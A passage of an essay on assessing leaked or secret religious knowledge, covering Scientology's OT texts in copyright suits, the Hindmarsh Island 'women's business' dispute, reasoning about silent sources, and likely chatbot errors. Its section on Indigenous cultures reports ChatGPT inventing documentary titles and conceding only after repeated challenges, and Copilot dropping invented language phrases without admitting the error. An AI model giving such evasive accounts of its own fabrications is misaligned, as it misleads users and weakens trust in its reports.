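In December 1983, Robin Scott and two others stole upper-level texts from church offices in Copenhagen. According to a court opinion in Operation Clambake's *Scientology Court Files*, the texts included bulletins on "New Era Dianetics for Operating Thetans", known as NOTs. The church recovered the documents but maintained that others had already copied them. David Mayo, a former associate of Hubbard who had helped prepare the upper levels, was by then running the Church of the New Civilization in California. A district judge found the new church's texts "essentially identical" to the stolen ones.

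Mayo testified he had written his versions from memory, but the judge did not believe him because the texts were too long, too detailed and too close in wording to the originals. Mayo also said he was the main author of the church's own versions, whereas the church insisted that Hubbard had created everything. Because the authorship is disputed, even a word-for-word copy of the official text can name the wrong author.

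Larry Wollersheim, a former member, was suing the church in Los Angeles at the time. A follower of Mayo's group gave copies of the texts to Leta Schlosser, who passed them to Margaret Singer. Wollersheim's lawyer obtained them when he questioned Singer and another witness under oath. On 1 November 1985 the court refused to seal its file. Urban writes that some 1,500 Scientologists crowded into the court buildings and swamped the clerks with photocopying requests so that nobody else could get the documents. The Los Angeles Times got them anyway and published a description that month.

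The church had more success against Mayo, at least for a few months. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientologists Win Major Court Victory Over Defectors, Documents* quotes a church lawyer who called the district judge's injunction the first decision to treat scriptures as trade secrets. Pregerson's court reversed the injunction in 1986, but by then it had effectively put Mayo's group out of business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientology Tenets Not Trade Secrets, U.S. Court Rules*.

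The second major leak came from Steven Fishman, a former member convicted of mail fraud in 1990. He said the church had brainwashed him into committing the crime to pay for his auditing, and the church sued him for libel. According to a later U.S. District Court judgment in the Lerma case, he filed a declaration on 14 April 1993 with 69 pages of confidential texts attached. Scientologists took turns checking out the file each day and kept it until the clerk's office closed, but copies reached the internet.

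A reader can accept most of the pages as genuine without trusting Fishman, because he filed documents and the church had to decide whether to claim them. If he had only described the texts, their authenticity would depend on his honesty, and his fraud conviction would count heavily against him.

Arnaldo Lerma, another former member, posted texts from the Fishman file online in 1995. RTC sued him and then added The Washington Post, which had quoted a few passages, to the suit. Brinkema ruled that the newspaper's brief quotations were fair use, an exception in copyright law for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. *Posting of Scientology document on the Internet not "fair use"*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that Lerma lost because he had posted an entire document with almost no comment. He had to pay $2,500 for five infringements. According to *goodman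 response*, the judgment covered OT II and OT III, though judges also held that posting the texts online had ended any trade-secret protection.

RTC also sued Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, and Netcom, the company that provided the internet connection. Erlich had posted confidential texts to an online discussion group. He said eight of them had already appeared there anonymously and another had come to him anonymously by mail. He therefore could not say who had made those copies, although he had seen confidential material as a member.

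Lerma and The Washington Post both used the Fishman file, and so did Karen Spaink, a Dutch journalist who put it online and won three times in Dutch courts. Their versions of a page therefore count as one source, even if they all agree.

Scholars can also describe the legal position loosely. Urban writes that courts ruled the Fishman material to be "in the public domain". In copyright law, the phrase means that nobody holds the copyright, and Lerma's defeat shows that this was not true of OT II and OT III, although the material is easy to find. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com*, Judge Whyte (1995) found one text that met the legal definition, a 1961 document whose copyright nobody appeared to have renewed. A chatbot that learned Urban's phrase could wrongly tell a user that anyone may republish OT III.

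### From a legal claim to a genuine text

A lawsuit over a leaked document supports its authenticity in four steps.

1. A person who sues for copyright infringement must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied the work. Whyte also looked for evidence that each work was registered and that the rights had passed from Hubbard to the organisations that were suing.
2. By claiming a text called OT III, RTC therefore committed itself to saying that Hubbard had written such a text and that RTC now held the rights.
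3. To prove copying, someone has to compare the two versions. RTC gave Brinkema a sealed binder of passages copied from Lerma's computer, and Erlich admitted most of the copying.
4. If the versions match, the leaked passage reproduces a text that the church has.

McShane's testimony strengthens this inference. He said that every copy outside the church came from theft or other improper conduct, which makes sense only if the church regarded those copies as genuine.

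Someone can own the copyright in a text they stopped using decades ago, but a trade secret must have economic value because it is secret. McShane's testimony about income therefore suggests that the texts as a group were in use in 1995, though it does not show that any particular page was. Whyte complained that RTC seemed to claim whole works as secrets, which made it impossible to tell when publishing parts of them had destroyed the secret.

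The church's motives weaken the inference somewhat. Brinkema concluded that RTC's main purpose was to stifle criticism and harass critics, so RTC might have claimed more than it owned. Its lists were also not entirely accurate, since Whyte found no evidence that Erlich had copied two of the works on them. A reader should therefore check whether the claim covers the particular text.

Even a successful claim does not show that every page of a bundle is genuine, unless someone compared every page. It also does not show that the leak is complete, and Whyte thought that the value of the texts might depend on having the whole course. It does not show how members understand the text, either. McShane described the material as "processes and the theory behind those processes", so an outsider may be reading instructions for an exercise without having done it.

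### The disputed text of OT VIII

The Fishman papers included a text labelled OT VIII, dated 5 May 1980. Its writer claims to be Hubbard, attacks Jesus, and links himself with the Antichrist and the future Buddha. RTC at first claimed all the Fishman papers. It later excluded this text and called it a forgery, according to Urban, who cites Westword's *Stalking the Net*. The exclusion probably explains why Urban says Fishman's 69 pages went up to OT VIII, while the judgment against Lerma repeats RTC's description of them as OT I to OT VII.

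RTC's lawyer seems to have meant the same text at a hearing in September 1995, when he complained that The Washington Post had printed "phony" material made up to attack Jesus. He said RTC did not claim it. Brinkema did not name the level in her opinion, but the description fits OT VIII.

RTC made its other claims more credible by disowning one text, which showed that it would not claim everything. But its denial is only weak evidence of forgery, because a church would have good reason to disown a text so offensive to Christians even if its founder had written it. RTC's original claim is also weak evidence that the text is genuine, because its lawyers may have claimed the whole bundle before anyone checked each page.

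The content also doesn't show whether Hubbard wrote the text. He had already linked himself with the future Buddha in *Hymn of Asia*, a work from the 1950s. He may have repeated the idea, or a forger may have borrowed it, much as Taxil based his hoax on real Masonic rituals.

Former members who reached OT VIII disagree about whether the text is real. One of them, George Witek, says he received it in 1988. He interviewed others at that level, and about half said it was real and half said it was fake. WikiLeaks later published a completely different version of OT VIII.

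The church may have issued the Fishman text and then replaced it, so that people who took the level at different times honestly remember different documents. Alternatively, the text may be a forgery, and some of Witek's interviewees may have misremembered or been influenced by the version online. Asking each person when they took the level could help decide between these explanations. If the church replaced the text, those who recognise it should mostly have taken the level early, whereas the year should make little difference if the text is a forgery. Urban does not report the years, and he considers the question difficult or impossible to settle at present.

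### Levels that the church replaced or never released

Starting in the late 1970s, the church replaced the original levels OT IV to OT VII with new ones, several of them based on the NOTs material. It added "New" to their names, but people often leave the word out. A leaked text labelled "OT V" may therefore be authentic but describe a course that nobody in the church takes any more. Readers could not tell this from a copyright lawsuit over the text, because the copyright continues after the course is replaced.

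Because old and new levels share numbers, a chatbot is also likely to mix them in one account. For example, it could take the purpose of OT V from a description of the new level and the exercises from a leak of the old one. Both parts would be genuine and labeled OT V, so a reader needs the date of the course as well as its number.

Levels IX to XV may have no text. The church's leader, David Miscavige, says that he has them in Hubbard's handwriting and will release them at the right time. Mark Rathbun, his former chief lieutenant, says that nothing exists beyond OT VIII. Hubbard stated in a 1973 advertisement that perhaps fifteen levels above OT VII existed as notes, but the current chart has only eight. A chatbot asked what OT IX teaches should therefore say that the church has not released it and that former insiders dispute whether it exists.

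### How far to trust former members

Bryan Wilson, a sociologist of religion at Oxford, argued in a 1994 essay that courts and researchers should not readily treat apostates, former members who turn against a group, as reliable witnesses. In his view, they have a motive to present themselves as victims who have since seen the truth, because doing so restores their self-esteem. The Church of Scientology has published the essay, which helps it in disputes with critics, but that does not make the argument wrong.

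Wilson's argument concerns motive, but a person with a strong motive can still be accurate. In 1996 the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki compared accounts by people who had left religious communities with accounts by people who had stayed, and found the leavers about as reliable. This is evidence against the idea that leaving makes people unusually poor witnesses. It doesn't show that leavers tell the truth, because reliability in this kind of research means consistency, such as giving the same answer when asked again, and a group of former members could be consistently wrong.

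Massimo Introvigne, an Italian scholar of new religions, questioned whether their best-known former members are typical. In 1999 he published a survey of former members of the esoteric group New Acropolis in France. He sorted them into three types, drawing partly on the work of the sociologist David Bromley. Defectors leave on terms negotiated with the group and often accept some of the blame. Ordinary leave-takers move on without strong feelings. Apostates become public opponents. Most of the former members were ordinary leave-takers, and apostates were a minority.

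If that holds for other groups, a model's training text gives a distorted picture of former members, because quiet leavers seldom publish anything. If 10 out of 100 leavers were apostates, and each was twenty times as likely as any other leaver to write about the group, apostates would produce 200 accounts for every 90 from everyone else, or 69%. A chatbot's summary of "what former members say" would then be based mostly on accounts from a tenth of them.

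However, Introvigne's survey shows only that apostates are unusual, which doesn't mean they are wrong. Someone who left quietly after an introductory course may feel no resentment but knows nothing about OT VIII, and a hostile former executive may be the only person willing to describe it.

Scholars and journalists still argue about using former Scientologists as sources. Ortega (2017), a journalist who covers Scientology, published an exchange in which Urban said that both professions shared an interest in accurate and nuanced information. In a review of Urban's work, Ortega recalled that Urban had objected to Lawrence Wright's use of former Scientologists in *Going Clear*, an objection Ortega called common in religious studies. Urban himself relies on Witek and Rathbun for OT VIII, presumably because hardly anyone else who knows the level will discuss it.

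Scholars can have something to gain, as former members do. The sociologist Stephen Kent writes in *Lawyer Massimo Introvigne Whines About My Professional Fees* that J. Gordon Melton, a scholar associated with Introvigne, had served as an expert witness or written affidavits for several groups, including Scientology. Kent accepts that experts are entitled to payment but says he has never seen Melton's fees disclosed. His article is a polemic in which he defends himself against criticism of his own fees. Current members have interests too. Thirty-five people backed McShane's account of the church's security measures, and some of them may have wanted the church to win.

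Asking how a witness could know a particular fact is more useful than accepting or rejecting former members as a class. Erlich's claim to have known confidential texts is credible because the church produced the confidentiality agreements he had signed. Mayo had helped prepare the upper levels, but the judge doubted that he could recite them from memory. A former member may be able to confirm that a course exists without being a reliable source for its exact wording.

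### A text, its teaching and belief in it

The most famous leaked text is OT III, which describes a catastrophe 75 million years ago and a galactic ruler called Xenu. The cartoon *South Park* mocked the story in 2005. In January 2017 Urban found about 764,000 Google results for "Xenu" and only 50,200 for "Operating Thetan". Such counts are rough, but a ratio of about fifteen to one suggests that a model would learn far more about Xenu than about the levels in which he appears.

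If a user asks a chatbot whether Scientologists believe in Xenu, a simple "yes" would combine three claims that need different evidence. The table compares OT III with the disputed text of OT VIII and the unreleased OT IX.

| Claim | OT III | The Fishman text of OT VIII | OT IX |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text exists | Yes; RTC won a copyright judgment over it | Yes, but the church calls it a forgery | Disputed |
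| Members are taught this | Yes, in outline, once they reach the level | Former members disagree | No; the church has not released it |
| Members believe this literally | Not established, and probably varies | Not established | Nobody outside the leadership could have read it |

Evidence that members are taught the OT III story comes from the church itself as well as from the leaks. In 1977 its magazine *Advance!* advertised the level by referring to a catastrophe 75 million years ago that still affected life on Earth. This confirms the outline of the story, but not Xenu's name or the other details in the leaked text.

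Literal belief is much harder to establish. Urban writes that most ordinary Scientologists know and care little about the advanced texts, and the church forbids them to read those texts early. Some people who have taken OT III may accept its story as history. Others may treat it as symbolic, or may value the auditing without thinking much about the story. Outsiders rarely learn which view a member holds, because members who take the level promise to keep it confidential. In 2009, the church's spokesman refused to answer an ABC interviewer's repeated questions about Xenu and eventually walked out.

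Judges cannot settle the question of belief either. Brinkema said it would be inappropriate for a court to decide how important confidentiality was to Scientology. She could still rule on whether Lerma had copied the texts, because she had the pages. A court lacks that evidence when it is asked to assess knowledge that nobody will disclose, as in the Hindmarsh Island dispute.

A good answer about Xenu could therefore be short. It would say that the story appears in a leaked text for the third OT level, that the church has treated the text as its own in court, and that most Scientologists have not reached that level. It would add that outsiders do not know how literally those who have reached it take the story.

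### Recorded chatbot answers about Scientology

Nobody appears to have published a chatbot's answer about the confidential levels and checked it. The available examples cover easier subjects. The Scientology Money Project (2023), a website critical of the church's finances, posted ChatGPT's description of the site without comment. ChatGPT called the site's founder, Jeffrey Augustine, a journalist and former Scientologist, and praised the site's "critical and independent perspective".

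In *ai predicts the future for scientology*, Mike Rinder, a former church spokesman turned critic, published a forecast that a reader had obtained from "Chat GPT (or perhaps another AI tool)". He considered it a good guide to Scientology's position in the world. Such a forecast depends on membership figures, which are disputed. Urban cites a poll in which the number of American Scientologists fell from 55,000 in 2001 to about 25,000 in 2008, but notes that the church rejects such statistics. In both cases, critics of the church published an answer that suited them, so these examples are weak evidence of what chatbots usually write.

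OT IX would make a useful test because the church has not released it. Researchers could ask language models what a member learns at that level and count the answers that describe its contents. They would need to exclude answers about higher levels that breakaway groups have devised. Any other detailed description would almost certainly be invented, and the researchers could publish the results without revealing anything confidential.

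## The Hindmarsh Island dispute over secret women's knowledge

In the Hindmarsh Island dispute in South Australia, officials and judges had to assess restricted knowledge that no earlier published source described, whereas judges in the Scientology lawsuits could compare leaked pages with the church's own. Some insiders said the knowledge existed, but others from the same people, and in some cases the same family, had never heard of it.

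### The marina, the bridge and the envelopes

Hindmarsh Island lies near the mouth of the River Murray, opposite the town of Goolwa, on the traditional lands of the Ngarrindjeri, an Aboriginal people. *Chapman v Luminis Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2001), Justice von Doussa's judgment in the Federal Court of Australia, sets out the history in detail. In the 1980s Tom and Wendy Chapman's company built a marina on the island. Vehicles could cross only by ferry, with waits of several hours on busy holidays. In April 1990 the state approved a bridge and a much larger marina.

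Rod Lucas, an anthropologist working for the developers, had searched published Ngarrindjeri stories and found no specific reference to the island. He reported that there was "no extant mythology" about sites there. He wrote that the details were "probably lost to us now", so he took the gap in the books to mean that nobody still had the knowledge.

In 1994 a Ngarrindjeri heritage committee asked the federal government to protect the area. Some Ngarrindjeri women said the area had a significance that only women were entitled to know. Doreen Kartinyeri, a historian and genealogist, said she had learned of it from a woman she called Auntie Rose, who told her not to reveal it to men.

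Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, appointed a law professor, Cheryl Saunders, to report on the request. Kartinyeri disclosed some of the knowledge to Saunders and to Deane Fergie, an anthropologist working for the women's side. Fergie recorded it in two appendices and put them in envelopes marked "To be read by women only". Tickner never read them, but a female adviser did, with Kartinyeri's permission. On 9 July 1994 he banned the bridge for 25 years.

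In February 1995 a Federal Court judge quashed the ban because the public notice had been inadequate and Tickner had not properly considered the submissions. Neither reason concerned whether the knowledge was genuine.

By then other Ngarrindjeri women, including Dorothy Wilson and Dulcie Wilson, were denying that there was any secret "women's business", an Australian term for matters that Aboriginal tradition reserves for women. They had not seen the contents of the envelopes. In May 1995 Dorothy Wilson said on television that men had been the first to mention the women's business. In June Doug Milera, a Ngarrindjeri man, told journalists that he had helped to make it up. He later withdrew the admission and said he had been drunk during a television interview.

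### What each inquiry had to decide

The state government responded with a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, in which Iris Stevens had to report whether the women's business described in the envelopes was a fabrication. The women who claimed the knowledge refused to take part, saying that no group's spiritual beliefs had ever been scrutinised in this way. Stevens chose not to compel them, so she had neither Kartinyeri's testimony nor the envelopes. She inferred their contents mainly from the public parts of the two reports and from Fergie's answers under cross-examination.

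According to the Federal Court, Stevens reported on 19 December 1995 that "the whole of the 'women's business' was a fabrication", intended to obtain an order against the bridge.

Critics had objected to Stevens's instructions from the start. According to Green Left's *Jolt for Hindmarsh Island commission*, the Conservation Council of South Australia pointed out that the instructions called for a full investigation if any aspect of the women's business was fabricated, but not if it proved genuine. *Unfinished Business* (1999), a chronology by anonymous opponents of the bridge, complains that Stevens did not specify how, when or by whom the business was fabricated. This may be true of her formal finding, but von Doussa's summary of her report shows that she relied on particular meetings in April and May 1994 and on Milera's confession.

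| Inquiry | Question | Access to the restricted knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, 1994 | Was the area significant in Aboriginal tradition, and did the bridge threaten it? | Kartinyeri disclosed part of it | The minister could find the area significant |
| Royal Commission, 1995 | Was the women's business a fabrication? | None; Stevens inferred the contents | Fabrication |
| Justice Jane Mathews, 1996 | Did a new request for protection have enough support? | None; the women withheld it | Too little evidence that the bridge would desecrate the area; no finding on the women's knowledge |
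| Federal Court, 2001 | Did anyone owe the developers damages? | Women who had read the envelopes testified in closed session | Claims dismissed; fabrication not proved |

The Chapmans brought the Federal Court case against Tickner, the federal government, Saunders, Fergie and the consultancy company that had engaged Fergie. Both sides told von Doussa at the start that he did not need to decide whether the knowledge was genuine. The question became one of the main issues anyway, and late in the trial the Chapmans formally alleged that the knowledge was not a genuine tradition. Because they made the allegation, they had to prove it.

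Von Doussa heard the evidence about the envelopes in a court closed to the public and to every man except himself, and he allowed each party two female lawyers. He sealed his findings about the contents. The findings are also incomplete, because the witnesses had forgotten much of what they had read and Kartinyeri had probably not told them everything.

On 21 August 2001 he wrote that he was "not satisfied on the evidence before this Court" that the Chapmans had proved on the balance of probabilities that the knowledge "was not part of genuine Aboriginal tradition". The summary issued with the judgment reads, "I am not satisfied that the restricted women's knowledge was fabricated" (Federal Court of Australia, 2001).

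The ruling does not establish that the knowledge was genuine, because a judge who thought the chances exactly even would have had to reach the same result. Von Doussa did say that he disagreed with the Royal Commission, and he explained why at length. But he warned that anyone who wanted a definitive answer from a court was expecting "the impossible".

He also heard different evidence. Kartinyeri and nine other Ngarrindjeri women testified that the knowledge existed, and eight of the women who denied it testified for the Chapmans. He found the witnesses on both sides sincere in their beliefs, although he doubted Dorothy Wilson's memory of the crucial meetings. His judgment did not overturn the Commission's report, because he was not hearing an appeal and the court and the Commission answered different questions.

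### A secret that came out late

Stevens was suspicious because the claim emerged when construction was about to begin. Von Doussa replied that the holders of a genuine secret would also wait to reveal it until nothing else could protect the place. He quoted J. H. Wootten, who had written in an earlier report on a dam near Alice Springs that Aboriginal people "prefer not to mention the existence of a sacred site" until it is close to destruction.

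The claim is therefore about as likely to have emerged late if it is true as if it is false, so its timing is weak evidence either way. The ratio of these two probabilities, the test applied earlier to words that ChatGPT might have taken from a war game, is close to 1.

The dates also fit badly with Stevens's theory that the story began in April or May 1994. Two Ngarrindjeri men had already told a retired judge in January that the bridge would offend against the island's spiritual character. However, one of them was Milera, and their statement does not count against an earlier invention.

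### What the Berndts recorded

The most important argument that the secret women's knowledge was fabricated was that earlier researchers had found none. Ronald and Catherine Berndt, two leading anthropologists, did fieldwork with Ngarrindjeri people in 1939 and the early 1940s. Their main informants were a man, Albert Karloan, and a woman, Pinkie Mack. The Berndts wrote up most of the material soon afterwards, but their book, *A World That Was*, did not appear until 1993, after Ronald's death.

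The Berndts did not mention secret women's knowledge, and they wrote in their book that the society appeared to have had no secret-sacred rituals that separated the sexes. In another paper, Catherine Berndt wrote that differences between men and women in religious affairs "were minimal", which she found remarkable. If she was right, any body of knowledge reserved for women would be out of place in that society.

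Philip Clarke, an anthropologist at the South Australian Museum, told the Federal Court that such knowledge could not be genuine, because it contradicted the Berndts' work and his own research. Kenneth Maddock, another anthropologist called by the Chapmans, said if Fergie was right, she had made a significant discovery. He conceded that it would be naive to think researchers had recorded every tradition.

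The first reply is in the book's own foreword, where Robert Tonkinson cautioned that the study rested on the "memories of fallible people", and on very few of them. The Berndts' interests, their questions and their choices about what to write down had also shaped it. The Berndts themselves acknowledged gaps.

Fergie then obtained a court order to read the original field notes, which Ronald Berndt's will had closed to researchers for 30 years. She found that a passage Clarke relied on, in the introduction to the first chapter, was missing from the 1940s text. In her opinion, the Berndts had added it around the time of publication with no field note to support it. She also thought the notes made it more likely that some knowledge was restricted by sex. Fergie was defending herself against a lawsuit, so she had a reason to read them that way. But Maddock also had access to the notes, and von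 Doussa did not understand him to dispute her selection of the relevant material.

Howard Morphy, an anthropologist who testified for the other side, found plenty of evidence in the published book that secret women's knowledge had existed, including practices restricted to women. Unlike Tonkinson, he accepted that the Berndts had recorded relevant facts and disputed only their general conclusion.

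### A woman who asked a woman

Critics could answer that Alison Brookman, then a young researcher, had asked the right person. In June 1939 she interviewed Pinkie Mack to find out whether Ngarrindjeri women had any secret ceremonial life. An interview with that purpose is much better evidence than a general book.

Brookman's notes are ambiguous. One page has the word "secret" in its heading, and the account on it appears to break off. Mack translated all but three of the Ngarrindjeri words in Brookman's descriptions of the culture. Two of the three are on that page, and one of those two means taboo, secret or sacred.

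Brookman testified that by "secret" she had meant only "private", though she accepted that Mack might have said at that point that she could not go on. Brookman had no independent memory of the conversation, which had taken place some sixty years earlier. In 1995, Philip Jones of the South Australian Museum sent her a copy of the notes and wrote that he and several colleagues believed no defined category of secret women's business had existed. Von Doussa thought this was an unfortunate way to ask a witness for her own view.

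He accepted that the page might be another sign of a secret women's domain. Even a sceptic could accept this cautious conclusion, because an untranslated word might equally reflect embarrassment, fatigue or an oversight.

On the anthropology as a whole, von Doussa chose between the experts rather than evaluating the sources himself. He preferred Diane Bell, Neale Draper and Steven Hemming, who found "a measure of support" for the women's claim in the historical material. Clarke's diaries had shown that he rejected Fergie's opinion within hours of hearing of the ban, before he had read either report. This is a strong objection to Clarke, but the experts on the other side had commitments too. Bell had advised the women on their second request for protection, and Draper had prepared the heritage report used in the first.

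### Knowledge that passes to one daughter

The women who denied the claim were Ngarrindjeri themselves, so they posed a different problem than the Berndts did. The Chapmans also called two of Auntie Rose's granddaughters, who said they had not received the knowledge. The Chapmans argued that Auntie Rose was unlikely to have told Kartinyeri but not her own descendants.

According to Kartinyeri, a mother passed the knowledge to a daughter or, failing that, to another close relative, and only if she thought it appropriate. A woman might withhold it from a relative who had lost interest in the old ways. Several of the women who denied the claim saw those ways as historical curiosities with no place in their lives as Christians. Kartinyeri had spent long periods talking with Auntie Rose about Ngarrindjeri life while researching the family's genealogy.

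Other testimony also supported the view that women passed restricted knowledge only to chosen people. Veronica Brodie gave evidence about a mother who had given restricted information to one daughter and not the other. One of the Chapmans' own witnesses said an aunt had told her about a secret place, and that she would keep it to herself until she chose someone to tell. One of Auntie Rose's granddaughters did not deny that the women's knowledge was probably genuine, but she resented that Kartinyeri had received it instead of her.

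Stevens had also found that only one woman, Kartinyeri, knew the tradition, and thought this implausible for something so important. The finding depended on Dorothy Wilson's memory that Kartinyeri had said so at a meeting. Other women at the meeting did not support Wilson's account, and Fergie's report had named four custodians. The Federal Court of Australia therefore rejected this part of the case.

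If these replies use secrecy to explain every denial and every gap, no evidence could count against the claim. The solution is to ask how likely each person was to know and share the information, and how likely each book was to contain it.

### How much silence proves

Suppose that a source does not mention some tradition. If the tradition never existed, the source would almost certainly be silent. If it did exist, the source might still be silent. Let *r* be the probability that the source would have recorded the tradition if it existed. The probability of silence is then 1 in the first case and 1 − *r* in the second, which gives:

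odds after the silence = odds before × (1 − *r*)

If the odds that the tradition existed start even and the source was 90% likely to record it, the source's silence lowers the odds to 1 to 10, and the probability drops from 50% to about 9%. If the source was only 10% likely to record it, the probability drops to about 47%. The more likely a source was to record a tradition, the more its silence counts against it. Silence never counts in favour, because it multiplies the odds by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the probability that the source would have recorded the tradition, and 1 − *r* cannot be greater than 1.

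For an ethnography, *r* is the product of several probabilities. The researcher has to reach someone who knows the tradition and ask a relevant question. That person has to be willing to answer, and the researcher has to write the answer down and publish it.

Suppose an ethnographer reached a woman who knew the tradition, asked her about it, and had an 80% chance of publishing whatever she said. If the woman was 90% likely to answer, *r* is 0.72, and the tradition's absence from the published book lowers an even chance that it existed to about 22%. If she was only 20% likely to answer, *r* is 0.16 and the chance falls only to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument from the Berndts is strong only if Pinkie Mack would have spoken openly about such things to a visiting researcher. The two sides disagree about whether she would have.

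Silence from several sources can be stronger evidence than silence from one. Five independent sources with an *r* of 0.16 would lower an even chance to about 29%. But sources are not independent if all the informants followed the same rule of secrecy, because that rule would explain every silence.

The rule also applies to the relatives. Auntie Rose's granddaughters were more likely to have learned the knowledge than an unrelated woman in another town, so their not knowing it is stronger evidence than hers. Von Doussa acknowledged this when he called the Chapmans' argument about the granddaughters "one for consideration".

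The value of an explicit statement, such as the Berndts' claim that there were apparently no separate secret rituals, depends on its basis. It is testimony if an informant told them so. If they inferred it because nobody had mentioned any, it adds no new evidence, and a chatbot that cited both the gap in the record and the Berndts' conclusion might be counting the same evidence twice.

Stevens found that Kartinyeri had probably introduced the Seven Sisters story to the Ngarrindjeri from the Western Desert. The story belongs to the Dreaming, the English name for Aboriginal traditions about ancestral beings and the places they shaped. *Unfinished Business* quotes Mathews's reply that "considerable material" refuted this finding and that several sources, some of them old, referred to the story in Ngarrindjeri culture. The discovery shows that an official inquiry could wrongly conclude that a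 story was missing from a tradition because it had overlooked the relevant sources. It does not show that the restricted knowledge was genuine, since the Seven Sisters story was public.

### What a chatbot could get wrong

Nobody appears to have published a test of chatbot answers about Hindmarsh Island, but the record suggests several likely errors.

A model could report the 1995 finding as final. That finding was simple and dramatic, and Adelaide's *Advertiser* announced it under the headline "Lies Lies Lies". The 2001 conclusion is worded as a double negative and appears deep in a judgment of more than 850 paragraphs. Text written before the judgment, including *Unfinished Business*, is still available for training, as are old descriptions of the temple endowment. A model could also make the opposite mistake of claiming that the Federal Court proved the tradition genuine.

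A model might also generate a false account in which a court lifted the ban because the women had lied. The Federal Court quashed the ban four months before the Royal Commission began. Secondary accounts also contain errors about the courts. For example, *Unfinished Business* says that the Federal Court ruled Mathews ineligible to conduct her inquiry, but the High Court made that ruling.

A model could treat the Berndts' book as a complete account and turn "appeared to have had no secret-sacred rituals" into "had no secret rituals". It might also describe the book as recent research because it was published in 1993, although the fieldwork was done half a century earlier.

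The problem is worse when a user asks what was in the envelopes. A model should say that the contents are not public, because the court sealed its findings, but it could instead repeat as fact a guess from the Commission's report. Von Doussa heard evidence from people who had read the envelopes and found important differences between that guess and what they described.

Finally, a model could fill the gap with generic Dreaming material. The best-known Ngarrindjeri ancestral figure, Ngurunderi, chased a giant cod down the Murray. Von Doussa notes that, unlike the central figures of many Dreaming stories elsewhere in Australia, Ngurunderi did not create the country or its people. The land already existed, and he helped to reshape it. A model that described him as a typical creator would get even this public story wrong.

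### Documented errors about Indigenous cultures

Australian journalists and researchers have recorded this kind of substitution on other subjects. For ABC News' *Calls to protect Indigenous intellectual property from AI 'cultural theft'* (2025), the broadcaster's Indigenous affairs team asked ChatGPT for a Dreamtime artwork about the country of the Ngunnawal, on whose land the federal parliament stands. It produced a dot painting of two large lizards called goannas. Jude Barlow, a Ngunnawal elder, said that none of her people's art is dot painting.

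ChatGPT then wrote a story to go with the picture and named the goannas Buru and Yarra. Barlow explained that *buru* means kangaroo and *yarra* means goodbye. The journalists had asked for a new work, so the plot could not be false in the way a description can, but the language could be wrong. An elder was able to correct it because the words were not secret.

ChatGPT had said it would stay in a "safe zone" of generic symbols and avoid sacred or community-specific knowledge. This was a reasonable aim, but it led ChatGPT to label a generic style as Ngunnawal. Leaving out restricted knowledge does not make the rest accurate. ChatGPT could have declined, or offered a picture without calling it Ngunnawal.

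The ABC's test used only a few prompts and gives no error rate. In *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation*, McMaster, Morrison and colleagues (2026) instead told AI tools to adopt the persona of an Australian First Nations person, an instruction they call problematic. Four researchers then analysed their own responses to the output. They found that it was superficial and often culturally insensitive, and that it tended to treat many peoples as one. This method can help explain why an answer offends people who know the culture, but it cannot show how common such answers are. The prompt may also have encouraged stereotypes, because it asked for a typical person and did not specify a community.

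*What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (Alterator, Maddox and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer examples of confabulation. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for a Welcome to Country, a greeting that only an elder can give. Copilot's response explained this and offered an Acknowledgement of Country, which others may give, but added unrequested phrases in an Indigenous language that did not exist. When the researchers objected, Copilot removed the phrases without noting the error.

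ChatGPT also gave the researchers a list of documentaries about Indigenous Australians in the Second World War. It had invented every title by combining parts of real ones. When questioned, it suggested ways to find the films, and the researchers had to challenge it repeatedly before it said the films did not exist. A teacher can discover that a film is invented by searching a library catalogue, but has no such catalogue for checking an account of a ceremony.

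Reports from Canada describe similar problems, but the available evidence is thin. A summary of a news report, *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts*, says that models have fabricated Indigenous words and elders' teachings, and have produced "pan-Indigenous" material that blends separate peoples. The summary gives no examples, names no models and appears on a site for investors. An invented teaching is potentially more harmful than an invented word, because someone who reads that "the elders say" something may see no need to ask an elder, who could correct it.

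The summary also reports that systems built on sources chosen by a community make fewer such errors, citing researchers and kama.ai, a company that sells AI systems. Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026) provide better support for the approach in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*. They worked with archives about the Wororra people of Western Australia, including field notes from Francis Woolagoodja's grandfather, the lawman Sam Woolagoodja. They used Anthropic's Claude to decipher handwriting and compare genealogies, then restricted it to published research, verified archives and community-approved records. They report that its answers drew only on material they trusted, but they give no formal test results.

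Restricting the sources should reduce the mixing of one people's traditions with another's, but it cannot recover what an elder chose not to tell the person taking notes. If a user asked such a system about a tradition that the archive did not mention, the right answer would depend on whether the omission was evidence that the tradition did not exist. The court faced the same question with the Berndts' book.

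Vaughan and Woolagoodja also warn that general-purpose AI has no concept of knowledge restricted by gender, age or ceremonial authority. They are developing a closed system that the community would govern. Such a system would need to control who can ask it questions as well as what it can read. A public chatbot answers anyone who types a question, whereas von Doussa could clear men from the courtroom before the witnesses spoke.

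## How to check a claim that insiders will not confirm

A reader of a chatbot's account of a secret rite usually has only published texts to check it against. No insider will confirm or correct the account, and the reader cannot clear a courtroom and question witnesses, as von Doussa could. Historians of religion had the same problem long before chatbots existed.

### The double bind of secrecy

An outsider can't be sure what a tradition's secret is, and an initiate who knows it can't reveal it in good conscience. Hugh Urban calls this an ethical and epistemological "double bind". He raised the problem in *The torment of secrecy* in 1998 and restated it in his 2017 article on Scientology. He also asks whether trying to uncover another tradition's secrets is a kind of cultural theft.

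*I Am Afraid of Telling You This, Lest You'd Be Scared Shitless!*, a study of esoteric traditions in Bengal, quotes a scholar who calls the situation "lose-lose", because an unbeliever can only speculate and nobody trusts a believer. It also quotes an author who argues that an uninitiated writer has no first-hand knowledge, while an initiate who talks is too depraved to be worth listening to. But an initiate who breaks a promise of secrecy can still get the facts right. Samuel Prichard broke his Masonic oath in 1730, and historians still use his book.

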